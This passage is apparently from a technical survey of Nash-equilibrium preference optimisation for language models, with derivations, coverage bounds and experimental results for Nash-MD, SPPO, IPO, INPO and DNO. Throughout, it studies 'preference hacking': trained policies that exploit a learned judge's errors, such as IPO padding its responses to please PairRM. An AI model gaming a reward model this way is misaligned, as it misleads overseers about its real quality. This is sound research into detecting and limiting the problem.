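At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. This requires P̂(y ≻ π′) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) to have the same value for every response. Solving for π(y), and setting π′ equal to π because both players use the same policy at equilibrium, gives

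π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P̂(y ≻ π)/τ).

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write the same condition in logarithms in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and identify it as the shared target of the Nash methods with a KL penalty. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so solving it generally requires an algorithm such as Nash-MD.

With two responses the solution is explicit. Let μ write e once in a thousand times and g otherwise, and let P̂ prefer e to g 90 percent of the time. Against an opponent that writes g, e wins 0.9 of the time and g ties at 0.5. Against an opponent that writes e, e ties at 0.5 and g wins 0.1. The lead of e is 0.4 either way, and therefore also against any mixture, so

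π(e)/π(g) = (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.4/τ).

| Penalty strength τ | Probability of e at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.008 | over 99.99% |

The last row uses the penalty from the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues. The changeover is abrupt because the multiplier depends exponentially on 1/τ, so halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it from about 55 to about 2,981. The exploit becomes the more likely response once τ falls below 0.058. A rarer exploit needs a weaker penalty to become the more likely response, but at τ = 0.008 a lead of 0.4 is enough even for one that μ gives only about twice in 10²² attempts.

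The formula does not include P*, so if people really did prefer e 90 percent of the time, the penalty would hold back that improvement just as strongly.

Training against a fixed opponent, μ, instead of using self-play leaves every figure in the table unchanged, because the lead of e is also 0.4 against μ. All of the protection in this example therefore comes from the penalty rather than the equilibrium.

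One benefit of using win rates as payoffs is that they limit how much training can increase e's odds. A Bradley-Terry reward model that prefers e to g 90 percent of the time gives e a score about 2.2 higher. At τ = 0.1, reward training would multiply e's odds by exp(22) instead of the exp(4) obtained with win rates, and e would take over almost completely. Scores are unbounded, but with two responses the lead in win rate cannot exceed 0.5, so at τ = 0.1 the odds can grow at most 148-fold. Training against fixed μ has the same benefit, and an engineer could get the same 5 percent from the reward model by making τ about 5.5 times larger.

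With three responses, the choice of opponent starts to matter, and self-play can be the worse choice. In one case, the preference model is the P̂ that ranks e first, and μ writes o 89.9 percent of the time, g 10 percent and e 0.1 percent. Because μ usually writes o, a response's win rate against μ depends mostly on how it compares with o. Under P̂, g beats μ 68 percent of the time and e beats it 59 percent, so at τ = 0.008 a policy trained against μ writes g almost always.

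In self-play, the opponent improves and nearly stops writing o. That leaves mainly g and e. P̂ favors e over g by 0.05, which multiplies the odds of e over g by exp(0.05/0.008), or about 518. Since μ writes e a hundredth as often as g, the equilibrium policy writes e about 5.2 times as often as g, or 84 percent of the time. This policy beats μ in 61 percent of comparisons under P̂ but only 19 percent under P*, so it is a case of preference hacking. The policy trained against the fixed opponent would win 68 percent under P*. With a stronger penalty, τ = 0.05, self-play would also keep e below 2 percent.

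Whether a stronger opponent helps people depends on which comparisons P̂ has wrong, and an engineer who knew that could correct P̂ directly.

### Does the equilibrium change smoothly?

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than reward training to the makeup of the population, because it changes smoothly as the shares of different groups change. If this held in general, a small error in P̂ could cause only a small error in the policy.

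The rule about margins explains why it holds in their cyclic example. Each of their three groups has a firm preference on only one pair, so a group's share of the population determines the margin for that pair, which determines the weight of the remaining response. That weight equals the group's share, so it changes only as fast as the population does.

A case with only two responses shows that the claim does not hold generally. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which slightly more than half prefer one response and the rest prefer the other. The equilibrium policy always gives the majority's choice. If a few people change their minds and the majority reverses, the policy switches entirely to the other response, as the reward-trained policy does.

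A cycle keeps e from taking all the weight only while o beats e. In the cyclic P̂ above, e's weight rises as o's win rate over e falls from 60 percent towards 50. It is 0.667 at 55 percent, 0.769 at 51 percent, and almost exactly 0.8 just above 50 percent, where o has nearly all the rest. Just below 50 percent, e beats both other responses and its weight jumps to 1, which cuts the policy's true win rate against g from 10 percent to 5. At exactly 50 percent, any mixture of e and o with at least 80 percent e is an equilibrium.

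The jump is larger if the comparison between e and g changes instead. When P̂ gives e slightly more than a 50 percent chance of beating g, the equilibrium policy produces e two thirds of the time and g one third. If that estimate falls slightly below 50 percent, the equilibrium policy never produces e. Lowering the estimate by a fraction of a percentage point therefore raises the policy's true win rate against g from 20 percent to 50 percent.

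Liu and colleagues show that without ties, a mixed equilibrium contains at least three responses. The weights therefore have to jump, because a mixture of three cannot shrink gradually to two and then to one. More generally, *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) proves that in a randomly drawn game of this kind, the number of responses in the equilibrium mixture is odd with probability one.

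In larger cycles, the number of options in the equilibrium can change even when every majority stays the same. Geiger and colleagues analyse rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, in which each of five options beats two others and loses to two. The equilibrium includes all five when the margins are equal, but other margins can exclude two of them, although each option still beats the same two opponents. Getting every majority right is therefore enough to protect a Condorcet winner, as Shi and colleagues prove, but not to determine which responses a cyclic equilibrium contains.

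With a KL penalty, the equilibrium shifts continuously from one response to the other as P̂(e ≻ g) changes, instead of jumping, but the shift can still be steep. If μ produces g and e equally often, the odds of e at equilibrium are exp((P̂(e ≻ g) − 0.5)/τ). At τ = 0.008, raising P̂(e ≻ g) from 0.48 to 0.52 raises the probability of e from 8 to 92 percent.

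## How accurate the preference model must be

The equilibrium policy can change completely when P̂ crosses 50 percent on a single pair, but the change does not always leave people much worse off. If P̂ is nearly right on every pair, its equilibrium policy may produce quite different responses from the true equilibrium policy, but no opponent can beat it by a wide margin under people's actual preferences.

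To prove this, suppose that P̂ is within ε of P* on every pair of responses. A win rate is an average over pairs, so for any two policies the win rates under P̂ and P* also differ by at most ε. Therefore, for every opponent π′,

P*(π* ≻ π′) ≥ P̂(π* ≻ π′) − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε.

With ε = 0.03, π* wins at least 47 percent of human comparisons against any policy. No better bound is possible in general. Suppose P̂ rates e and g as equal, while people prefer g with probability 1/2 + ε. Then the policy that always writes e is an equilibrium under P̂, and it wins exactly 1/2 − ε of its human comparisons with g.

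With a KL penalty, the same step gives a useful guarantee against the reference policy:

P*(π_τ* ≻ μ) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π_τ*, μ) − ε.

Training can therefore leave the policy worse than μ only if ε is larger than τ times the distance between them. At τ = 0.008 and a distance of 10, P̂ could be wrong by 8 percentage points on every pair and people would still like the trained policy at least as much as μ.

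Nobody can check P̂ on every pair, because a language model can write far more responses than people could compare. Accuracy, the share of human labels that the model matches, does not measure ε either. On a pair where people split 70 to 30, even P* would match only 70 percent of their labels. A model that always picks the majority's favorite can still estimate a probability of 55 percent where the truth is 95, an error of 40 points.

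### From average error to a guarantee

A large enough test set can estimate an average error. Suppose both responses in each test pair come from μ, and let δ be the average of |P̂ − P*| over such pairs. Suppose also that neither π* nor its opponent gives any response more than C times its probability under μ. Then any pair of responses comes up in their match at most C² times as often as in the test data. The average error in the match is at most C²δ, so

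P*(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − C²δ.

With an average error of only one percentage point (δ = 0.01), the guaranteed win rate is 0.41 when C = 3. When C = 10, there is no guarantee, because C²δ is 1.

The three-summary example shows why the factor is needed. When μ wrote e once in a thousand times, P̂ was wrong by 50 points on 0.2 percent of the pairs, so its average error was only 0.1 points. A policy that always writes e has C = 1,000.

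The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, leads to a bound that falls more slowly with C. If that error is s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error in the match to Cs. (The bound by Hosseini and colleagues, 3εC, grows with coverage in a similar way.)

| C | Guaranteed win rate if the average error is 0.01 | Guaranteed win rate if the root-mean-square error is 0.01 |
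|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 10 | none | 0.40 |
| 50 | none | none |

The last column is based on a stronger assumption. If P̂ is wrong by 50 percentage points on 2 percent of pairs and exactly right on the rest, its average error is 0.01 but its root-mean-square error is 0.07.

The KL penalty limits C only loosely. At the penalised equilibrium, π(y) is μ(y) exp(P̂(y ≻ π)/τ) divided by a constant of at least 1, and a win rate is at most 1, so C can be as large as exp(1/τ). At τ = 0.1 that is about 22,000. To guarantee a true win rate of 0.4 against opponents within the same limit, the average error would have to be below 2 in 10 billion. The penalty alone does not ensure that a real run stays closer to μ than this, but the run may stay much closer, and an engineer can estimate how close.

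### Does the training distribution matter less in a preference game?

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model has an advantage over a reward model because a reward model depends on the distribution of its training data, while a preference model "essentially does not". They prove only the claim about reward models. When the Bradley-Terry model is fitted to unlimited comparisons between responses from a policy π, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against π. If one score per response cannot represent the preferences, a different π gives different scores.

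In the cyclic table from the beginning, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the data contain the three responses equally often, each wins half its comparisons and all three get the same score. If B makes up half of the data and A and C a quarter each, A wins 54 percent of its comparisons, B 50 percent and C 46 percent, so A gets the highest score. If C makes up half instead, B gets the highest score, even though the preferences are the same in all three cases.

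A preference model instead estimates the preference between each pair of responses directly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the estimate for a pair does not depend on how often that pair appeared in the data, as long as it could appear. When training runs in several rounds, engineers collect comparisons of the new policy's responses after each round. Munos and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model needs complete retraining each time, whereas a preference model can add to what it has already learned.

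The caveat about finite data also applies to approximate models, which leaves a "general expectation" that a preference model depends significantly less on its training distribution than a reward model does.

The argument is sound for pairs that are common in the data, but it does not help with responses missing from the data, which is where preference hacking occurs. A preference model's flexibility can be a handicap there. If one score per response accurately describes people's preferences, comparing g with o and e with o also determines how e compares with g. A general preference model has to learn that third comparison separately. For 100 responses, the Bradley-Terry model has 99 score differences to learn, while a general model has 4,950 pairs.

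### Unilateral coverage

The data must support comparing the equilibrium policy with every possible opponent, because an equilibrium policy has to do at least as well as any opponent it faces. They need not cover every pair of responses, since two other policies never have to be compared with each other. Cui and Du introduced this condition for two-player games in 2022. Researchers call it *unilateral coverage* because it concerns cases in which only one player departs from the equilibrium.

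Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) express it for preference games in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Let π̄ be the equilibrium policy under P*. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all policies π and responses y and y′, of

π(y) π̄(y′) / (μ(y) μ(y′)).

Of the three summaries, π̄ always writes g, so the data need to include comparisons of g with o and g with e, but don't need to compare o with e. If μ writes g 10 percent of the time and e 0.1 percent, the coefficient is 1/(0.1 × 0.001) = 10,000, and about one in 5,000 labelled pairs compares g with e.

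A language model can write any text, so some responses have almost no probability under μ and the coefficient is extremely large. Treating every text separately is too strict, because a preference model generalises between similar texts. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) therefore defines coverage in terms of features of the behavior. It also states that data covering only the equilibrium policies allow no guarantee, and that unilateral coverage is necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees in zero-sum games with several moves. Gupta and colleagues give the same condition for equilibria computed with pessimism, namely that all the preference functions consistent with the data must nearly agree on how the policy compares with each response.

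*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that when the game includes a KL penalty, the learned policy stays close to the true equilibrium policy if the payoff errors are small whenever one player uses the true equilibrium policy. The data does not have to cover the learned policy.

For preference games, a short argument gives a number. Let π̄_τ and π̂_τ be the penalised equilibrium policies under P* and P̂. In its own game, each does better than break even against the other, by at least τ times the KL divergence of the other policy from it. Adding the two inequalities gives

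τ [KL(π̂_τ, π̄_τ) + KL(π̄_τ, π̂_τ)] ≤ P*(π̄_τ ≻ π̂_τ) − P̂(π̄_τ ≻ π̂_τ).

Suppose P̂'s error in the win rate of π̄_τ against any single response is at most ε. The right-hand side is then at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities, because the errors cancel on responses to which both policies assign the same probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the left-hand side is at least τ times the square of that sum. The sum is therefore at most ε/τ.

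At τ = 0.1, an error of 2 points can move at most a tenth of the probability from one set of responses to another. At τ = 0.008, the bound no longer rules out any shift once the error reaches 1.6 points. A stronger penalty makes the equilibrium less sensitive to errors, but it also keeps the true equilibrium policy closer to μ, which limits how much that policy can improve on μ.

Unilateral coverage is also hard to verify. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) describes the condition as circular because it refers to the equilibrium policy under P*, which nobody knows before solving the game. An engineer can compute an equilibrium under P̂ and check whether the data cover that policy's comparisons, but if P̂ is wrong, the equilibrium under P* may be a different policy.

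### Two games with the same data

Huang and colleagues prove that covering the equilibrium policy alone is not enough, whatever algorithm is used. They construct two games with one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. In both games, a, b and c tie. The games differ only in how d does against the others.

| Probability that d beats | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1/2 |
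| c | 0 | 1 |

In Game 1, always answering a is an equilibrium because a ties with everything, but always answering b loses every comparison with d. In Game 2, the roles of a and b are reversed.

The labelled pairs come from a policy μ that writes response a with probability 1/2 and response b with probability 1/2. (In a more general version of the construction, μ also writes c.) Each game therefore has an equilibrium policy that the data cover well. Its coverage coefficient is 2, meaning that it makes no response more than twice as likely as μ does. But μ never writes d, and the labels are coin flips between tied responses, with the same distribution in both games, so no number of labels gives any information about d.

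A learner must choose its policy in the same way for both games. Always answering a is perfect in Game 1 but loses every comparison with d in Game 2. Mixing a and b equally loses to d 75 percent of the time in either game. Huang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of the games. Their scale runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a gap of 1/8 corresponds to an opponent that wins about 53 percent of the time.

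For these games, a direct calculation gives a larger figure. On Huang and colleagues' scale, the gap in Game 2 is twice the combined probability of a and c. The gap in Game 1 is at least twice the probability of d, and at least twice the amount by which the probability of b exceeds that of c. It follows that the two gaps add up to at least 1 for every policy, so one of them is at least 1/2, which corresponds to an opponent that wins 62.5 percent of the time. The policy that achieves this minimum writes b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, so it hedges by writing a response that nobody has evaluated.

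The learner in this theorem is even given two fully specified preference functions, one of which is correct. Training a real preference model means choosing among vastly more. The model may still generalise correctly to d, but that accuracy would come from its assumptions about similar responses, and comparisons between a and b cannot test those assumptions.

### Why Bradley-Terry preferences need less coverage

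No set of scores could produce both games. If a and b tie, they have the same score, so d must have the same win rate against each. But in Game 1, d ties with a and always beats b.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, Huang and colleagues prove a much better guarantee for a method with a stronger penalty than KL. The gap between the method's expected score and that of any given policy shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with the square root of that policy's coverage coefficient. So if μ gives the best policy's responses reasonable probability, the method finds a policy nearly as good, even if the data cover other responses badly. A response's score does not depend on its opponents, so the learner can rank the responses it has evidence about and avoid the rest. In Games 1 and 2, by contrast, which well-covered response is safe depends on how they compare with the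 missing one.

With limited data, general preference games therefore need wider coverage than reward maximisation does when scores describe the preferences. The guarantee for reward maximisation assumes that people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, which the cyclic examples violate, and it applies to a method built to be cautious about uncovered responses. Huang and colleagues explain that methods without such caution, including greedy optimisation of a learned reward, generally need data that cover every policy they might choose. So the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary reward training is safer than a Nash method on the same comparisons.

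Huang and colleagues also identify an intermediate condition for general preferences. They prove that a self-play version of their method reaches a small duality gap if, for any policy, the data cover some nearly best reply to it. Opponents may write uncovered responses as long as they gain little from them. Games 1 and 2 fail this condition. In Game 1, for example, the only reply that beats b is d, which the data do not cover. A prompt also fails the condition if the strongest objection to a common kind of answer is a kind of answer missing from the data. The guarantee further requires that the preference model be able to represent the true preferences.

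### Collecting comparisons during training

The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, but one could collect new comparisons as the policy changes. If the policy starts to write d, people will compare d with another response, and those comparisons will distinguish the two games.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) supports this reply for preferences determined by a limited number of parameters. Comparisons drawn from the current policy make the preference estimate accurate near that policy. A better estimate yields a better policy, whose responses give better coverage of the best policy. If engineers collect the first batch with a well-designed policy, which they can compute before training, all later rounds have near-optimal coverage.

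General preference games do not have that structure, and Nan and colleagues give a counterexample. They analyse INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), a self-play method that draws pairs of responses from the current policy, labels each pair using the true preferences, and fits the next policy to the labels. Their game has three responses. People always prefer a to b and b to c, and are evenly split between a and c. The reference policy μ almost always outputs b, and outputs a and c with probability exp(−1/(4τ)) each.

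At τ = 0.02, that probability is about 4 in a million. The penalised equilibrium policy nevertheless writes response a about 79 percent of the time, and people would prefer its responses to those of μ in about 80 percent of comparisons. But INPO learns only from responses it has sampled. As long as every sample is b, each pair compares b with itself, so every policy fits the labels equally well and the program may keep μ for the next round. After N comparisons, the chance that neither a nor c has appeared is at least 1 − 4N exp(−1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.02, this chance is still above 95 percent after 3,000 comparisons. At τ = 0.01, it is still about 95 percent after 900 million comparisons.

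The numbers grow so fast partly because Nan and colleagues make a and c rarer as τ falls. With a fixed reference policy, weakening the penalty would not make a good response harder to sample. The example is a worst case, and it also differs from preference hacking because INPO stays at μ after failing to find a better response, not because of a false judgment. Live comparisons are better at catching errors that the policy has begun to exploit than at finding opponents that would beat it, and an equilibrium guarantee covers those opponents too.

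Nan and colleagues' remedy is to look for informative opponents deliberately. Their method, ENPO (exploratory Nash preference optimization), trains a policy in rounds with three steps:

1. It collects pairs in which one response comes from an earlier policy and the other from an *explorer*, and estimates how often the responses collected so far beat the current policy.
2. It fits the next policy to these estimates, with an extra term that keeps it close to the current one.
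3. It chooses a new explorer, whose responses reveal the largest disagreement between the new policy and some alternative, relative to how far the existing pairs already limit that disagreement.

The paper proves that ENPO's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, without the exponential dependence on 1/τ. But the number of comparisons needed in round t grows like t³, which the paper does not try to reduce. The proof also assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium policy and nearly all the updates the method needs.

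DENPO, a version that needs less computation, was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. At the default step size, DENPO and INPO both won about 51 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with an AI judge. With a step size eight times larger and a weaker KL penalty, DENPO won 55 percent and INPO won 18 percent. The model won 36 percent before training. The experiment does not separate the effect of exploration from the effect of the term that keeps successive policies close together.

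The theory assumes that every label comes from P*, but in this experiment a fixed reward model supplied the training labels. An explorer can find good responses that self-play would miss, but it can also find rare responses that the reward model overrates. The labels for those responses then repeat the reward model's error.

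## Training runs against a fixed preference model

The theory bounds how badly an equilibrium policy can do under P* when P̂ contains errors, but only experiments can show how badly real policies do. To detect preference hacking, a researcher needs to track the policy's win rate against the reference policy μ during training, under both P̂ and people's judgments. The experiments below use another AI model in place of people, so their results depend on whether that model shares P̂'s biases.

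The table lists the main runs. In Nash-EMA, a relative of Nash-MD, the policy plays against an exponential moving average (EMA) of its own past parameters.

| Method | Policy | Judge in training | Main judge in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Fine-tuned summariser | Model fitted to human comparisons | PaLM 2 Large |
| Nash-EMA, summaries | T5 Large (770 million parameters) | T5 XL (3 billion) | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
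| Nash-EMA, helpfulness | PaLM (8 billion) | PaLM (8 billion) | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM (0.4 billion) | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Orca-2.5 (7 billion) | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |

### Nash-MD and its opponents

Nash-MD's developers trained several policies from the same summariser, which also served as μ. The policies differed mainly in their opponent, a blend of the current policy and μ. The method is plain self-play when μ has no weight in the blend, and the opponent is fixed when μ has all the weight. The developers then used PaLM 2 Large, a large language model, to compare the finished policies with each other and with a reward-trained policy. The table gives each policy's win rate in percent.

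| Weight on μ | Against μ | Against the reward-trained policy | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (μ only) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The best results came from small weights on μ, between 0.125 and 0.375, although at 0.25 the lead over self-play was negligible. Training against μ alone did worst, probably because a policy that already beats μ almost every time has little left to gain from training against it. Nash-EMA also trailed the reward-trained policy, winning 47 percent of comparisons at one averaging speed and 32 percent at a slower one.

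Nash-MD's developers say they were not trying to show that one approach is better. The preference game and the reward-trained baseline used different learned models to evaluate responses, and the quality of those models affects the outcome. The developers also used the same settings for all the Nash methods instead of tuning each one.

This experiment could detect a crude exploit. If the policies had learned to write text that only P̂ rated highly, PaLM 2 would probably not have preferred them to μ more than 94 percent of the time. But the experiment compares only finished policies, so it would not show whether a policy peaked halfway through training and then declined. It also does not compare PaLM 2's judgments with win rates under P̂. The win rates are not corrected for length, so some of the advantage over μ may come from longer summaries.

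### Nash-EMA on summaries

Gupta and colleagues tracked Nash-EMA during training on a similar task, summarising Reddit posts. They compared it with two common methods that do not use a game, REINFORCE, which trains the policy on scores from a reward model, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains it directly on labelled pairs. They also ran two pessimistic methods of their own. They saved each policy every 500 steps and had Gemini compare the policy's summaries with those of μ, in both orders to cancel any effect of position.

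The win rate under the training judge, P̂, kept rising for every method. Nash-EMA's win rate under Gemini levelled off below those of the pessimistic methods, and its summaries grew much longer than those in the original dataset. If Gemini is a fair substitute for people, the later part of this run fits the definition of preference hacking, because the win rate rose under P̂ but not under Gemini. This was much milder than the result for DPO, whose win rate under Gemini fell substantially with further training.

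The plateau probably understates the problem for an engineer who has no outside judge. Gupta and colleagues tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each standard method, from 0.00001 to 10, and kept the one that did best under Gemini, so the published Nash-EMA curve shows only that setting. In their REINFORCE runs with poorly tuned penalties of 0.01 and 0.001, the win rate under the reward model stayed close to 100 percent while the win rate under Gemini steadily fell.

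However, the evaluation may exaggerate the errors of P̂. The prompt described Gemini as an expert "who prefers very short and high quality summaries", whereas P̂ learned from human labels. If the labelers cared less about brevity, some of the disagreement between P̂ and Gemini comes from the prompt.

### Nash-EMA as a helpful assistant

The second task was to continue conversations between a person and an AI assistant, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. Nash-EMA appeared to succeed on this task. With Gemini as the judge, its win rate against μ was similar to that of the pessimistic methods, and it beat them in direct comparisons.

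Nash-EMA's responses were 40 to 50 percent longer than those of the pessimistic methods, and more than half were lists. REINFORCE's responses were about as long as Nash-EMA's, and nearly all were lists. The game therefore reduced the number of lists compared with ordinary reward training, but hardly reduced the padding. Training capped responses at 128 tokens, so the gap in length might otherwise have been larger.

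In one conversation, a user who has received a link to photos of a lake writes, "That is lovely. Thank you!" The reference policy replies, "You're welcome." Nash-EMA's policy instead describes the Caspian Sea's location, area and depth, and adds that there are many photos of it. Gupta and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference in style, so it doesn't show how often such replies occur.

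For this task, Gupta and colleagues prompted Gemini to judge only which response was more helpful, without mentioning length. They attribute Nash-EMA's high score to Gemini and the training judge both favoring long responses full of lists. When they repeated the evaluation with a prompt for helpful responses that were "not overly verbose", the pessimistic methods' win rates against Nash-EMA rose sharply, although the policies were the same.

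The original evaluation could miss the problem if its evaluator also overrated padding. Suppose people prefer a padded answer to a plain one 40 percent of the time, but P̂ predicts 60 percent. Training will then favor padding. If the evaluator overrates the padded answer by 15 points, its win rate will be 55 percent, and the change will look like an improvement. To detect the reversal, the evaluator's error must be below 10 points. Collecting more verdicts from the same evaluator would reduce sampling noise but not this bias.

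The revised prompt may have a bias of its own, because it tells Gemini to penalise verbosity and some people do want the longer answer, for example when they ask how to use the zoom on a camera. The experiment shows that the ranking of methods depends on the evaluator's instructions, but determining which instructions better match P* would take human ratings of the same responses.

### SPPO and PairRM

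Wu and colleagues trained their SPPO policies for three rounds, with about 20,000 prompts in each. For every prompt, the policy generated five responses, and they trained it on the ones that PairRM ranked highest and lowest. They also used PairRM to select the training settings. Each round's policy beat the previous one when PairRM compared them. This comparison could not detect preference hacking, because a policy that exploited PairRM would have produced the same result.

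Several other tests did not depend on PairRM. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with its own. A length-controlled version adjusts the win rate for differences in length. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six tests with known correct answers, including school mathematics and common-sense questions.

| Policy | Average length (characters) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Leaderboard average |
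|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 1,676 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 65.74 |
| Round 1 | 1,855 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 66.67 |
| Round 2 | 2,019 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 66.75 |
| Round 3 | 2,163 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 66.40 |
| Llama before training | 1,899 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 68.37 |
| Round 1 | 1,962 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 69.35 |
| Round 2 | 2,021 | 36.0 | 35.2 | 69.91 |
| Round 3 | 2,066 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 70.29 |

Mistral's responses grew 29 percent longer over the three rounds, and Llama's grew 9 percent longer. Length accounts for part of Mistral's apparent progress. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 7.5 points between rounds 1 and 3, but by only 3.7 points after controlling for length. Both policies still improved in every round with that control.

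Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that SPPO's gains are consistent, while DPO and IPO (identity preference optimization, another method that trains on pairs of responses) tend to get worse on other benchmarks. When they discuss the leaderboard, however, they write that all three methods decline after the first or second round. SPPO did better than this second statement suggests. Trained with SPPO, Mistral lost only 0.35 points in round 3 and stayed above its starting score, and Llama improved throughout. DPO ended 1.2 points below the start. But SPPO's gains were not consistent on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions. Mistral's average fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in round 1 before reaching 7.59 in round 3, and Wu and colleagues are not certain why.

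They suggest that the leaderboard decline may be an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model towards human preferences can reduce its general ability. This explanation depends on PairRM being a good substitute for human preferences. Alternatively, the later rounds may have fitted PairRM's errors. Leaderboard scores cannot show which explanation is right because they measure correct answers, not preferences. Asking people to compare responses from rounds 2 and 3 could. If people preferred the round 3 responses, the policy would have lost some ability while getting better at producing what they want. If they did not, it would have improved only as measured by PairRM.

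### IPO against the same judge

IPO provides clearer evidence of preference hacking. It is also a Nash method when engineers run it in rounds on the policy's own responses, and Wu and colleagues describe both it and SPPO as designed to reach the equilibrium. PairRM rated each round of IPO above the last, and in round 3 it preferred IPO to SPPO. Meanwhile, between rounds 1 and 3:

- the average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters;
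- the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8 to 20.1 percent;
- the leaderboard average fell from 66.52 to 64.72.

Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards longer responses. The problem would not have been visible in the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate, which rose from 20.8 to 22.5 percent over the same two rounds. By the end of round 3, the length-controlled win rate had lost part of its early improvement but was still higher than Mistral's before training.

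SPPO and IPO used the same preference model and aimed at the same equilibrium, so the equilibrium guarantee applies to both and cannot explain why SPPO did better. Wu and colleagues credit the stronger regularisation in SPPO's update. If they are right, SPPO avoided some of the hacking because of how its policy changed over three rounds of training.

A variation on SPPO also suggests that following PairRM more closely mainly added length. SPPO normally estimates a response's win rate from all five samples, but Wu and colleagues also tried using only the best and worst. After three rounds, the two-sample version had almost the same length-controlled win rate as the standard one (28.3 percent versus 28.5), but its responses averaged 1,961 characters instead of 2,163. Using two samples also makes each update smaller, because the better response's estimated win rate cannot exceed 75 percent.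 The result may therefore reflect gentler training rather than a less exact estimate.

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not over-optimise against PairRM. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the trained policy and used PairRM to pick one. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5 to 32.1 percent while hardly changing response length, so PairRM could still identify better responses. The result is good evidence that PairRM remained useful, but it cannot rule out hacking, because choosing among the 16 responses would not reveal a flaw that training had added to all of them, such as the same needless introduction.

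### Evaluators that share the judge's biases

In Direct Nash Optimization, training and evaluation overlapped almost completely. During training, GPT-4-Turbo graded the policy's responses on a six-point scale, along with its own answers. AlpacaEval then used GPT-4-Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. Over three rounds, the policy's win rate rose from 7 to 25 percent, or from 10.8 to 22.6 percent with length control, while its average response grew from 1,174 to 2,228 characters. The policy therefore improved by GPT-4-Turbo's standards. If GPT-4-Turbo overrates some feature of an answer, training will encourage that feature, and the feature will raise the AlpacaEval win rate.

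A fixed judge that already penalises padding can still limit it. The average length of responses sampled for the next round of training jumped from 162 to 671 words after the first round, but fell to 361 after the second. GPT-4-Turbo's grading instructions included conciseness as a criterion. The program also rejected very repetitive responses, which may have contributed to the fall.

The leaderboard provided a check that did not depend on GPT-4-Turbo. The average score rose from 65.2 to 67.5, but the score for school mathematics fell from 63.5 to 54.2. The mathematics score fell even lower, to 44.8, with a comparison method called SPIN, which needs no judge because it always treats a stored answer as better than the policy's own. The loss may therefore come from this style of training rather than from errors in the preference judgments, such as overlooked arithmetic mistakes.

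Some newer experiments use evaluators from outside the training process. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, using Nash-MD with PairRM as the judge. They also trained policies with a method designed to withstand errors in PairRM. Models from three families, DeepSeek, Gemma and Nemotron, then compared the results.

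The results depended heavily on the evaluator. One of the robust policies had a win rate against Nash-MD of 71 percent according to DeepSeek, 58 percent according to Gemma and 49 percent according to Nemotron. In one published example, Nemotron chose the shorter of two summaries because it was concise, while Gemma and DeepSeek chose the longer one because it gave more context. All three had the same instructions, which listed both conciseness and helpfulness. Using several evaluators can therefore reveal when a conclusion depends on one model's preferences, but it offers less protection against a bias they all share. These win rates compare Nash-MD only with the robust policies, so they cannot show whether training against PairRM made the original model better or worse.

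Nan and colleagues included the starting model in their comparison, and the INPO run with the larger step ended at half the starting model's win rate. Either reward hacking or unstable training could cause this drop. Distinguishing between them requires knowing whether scores under the reward model that labelled the training pairs kept rising as the benchmark results got worse.

### How far PairRM departs from a single score

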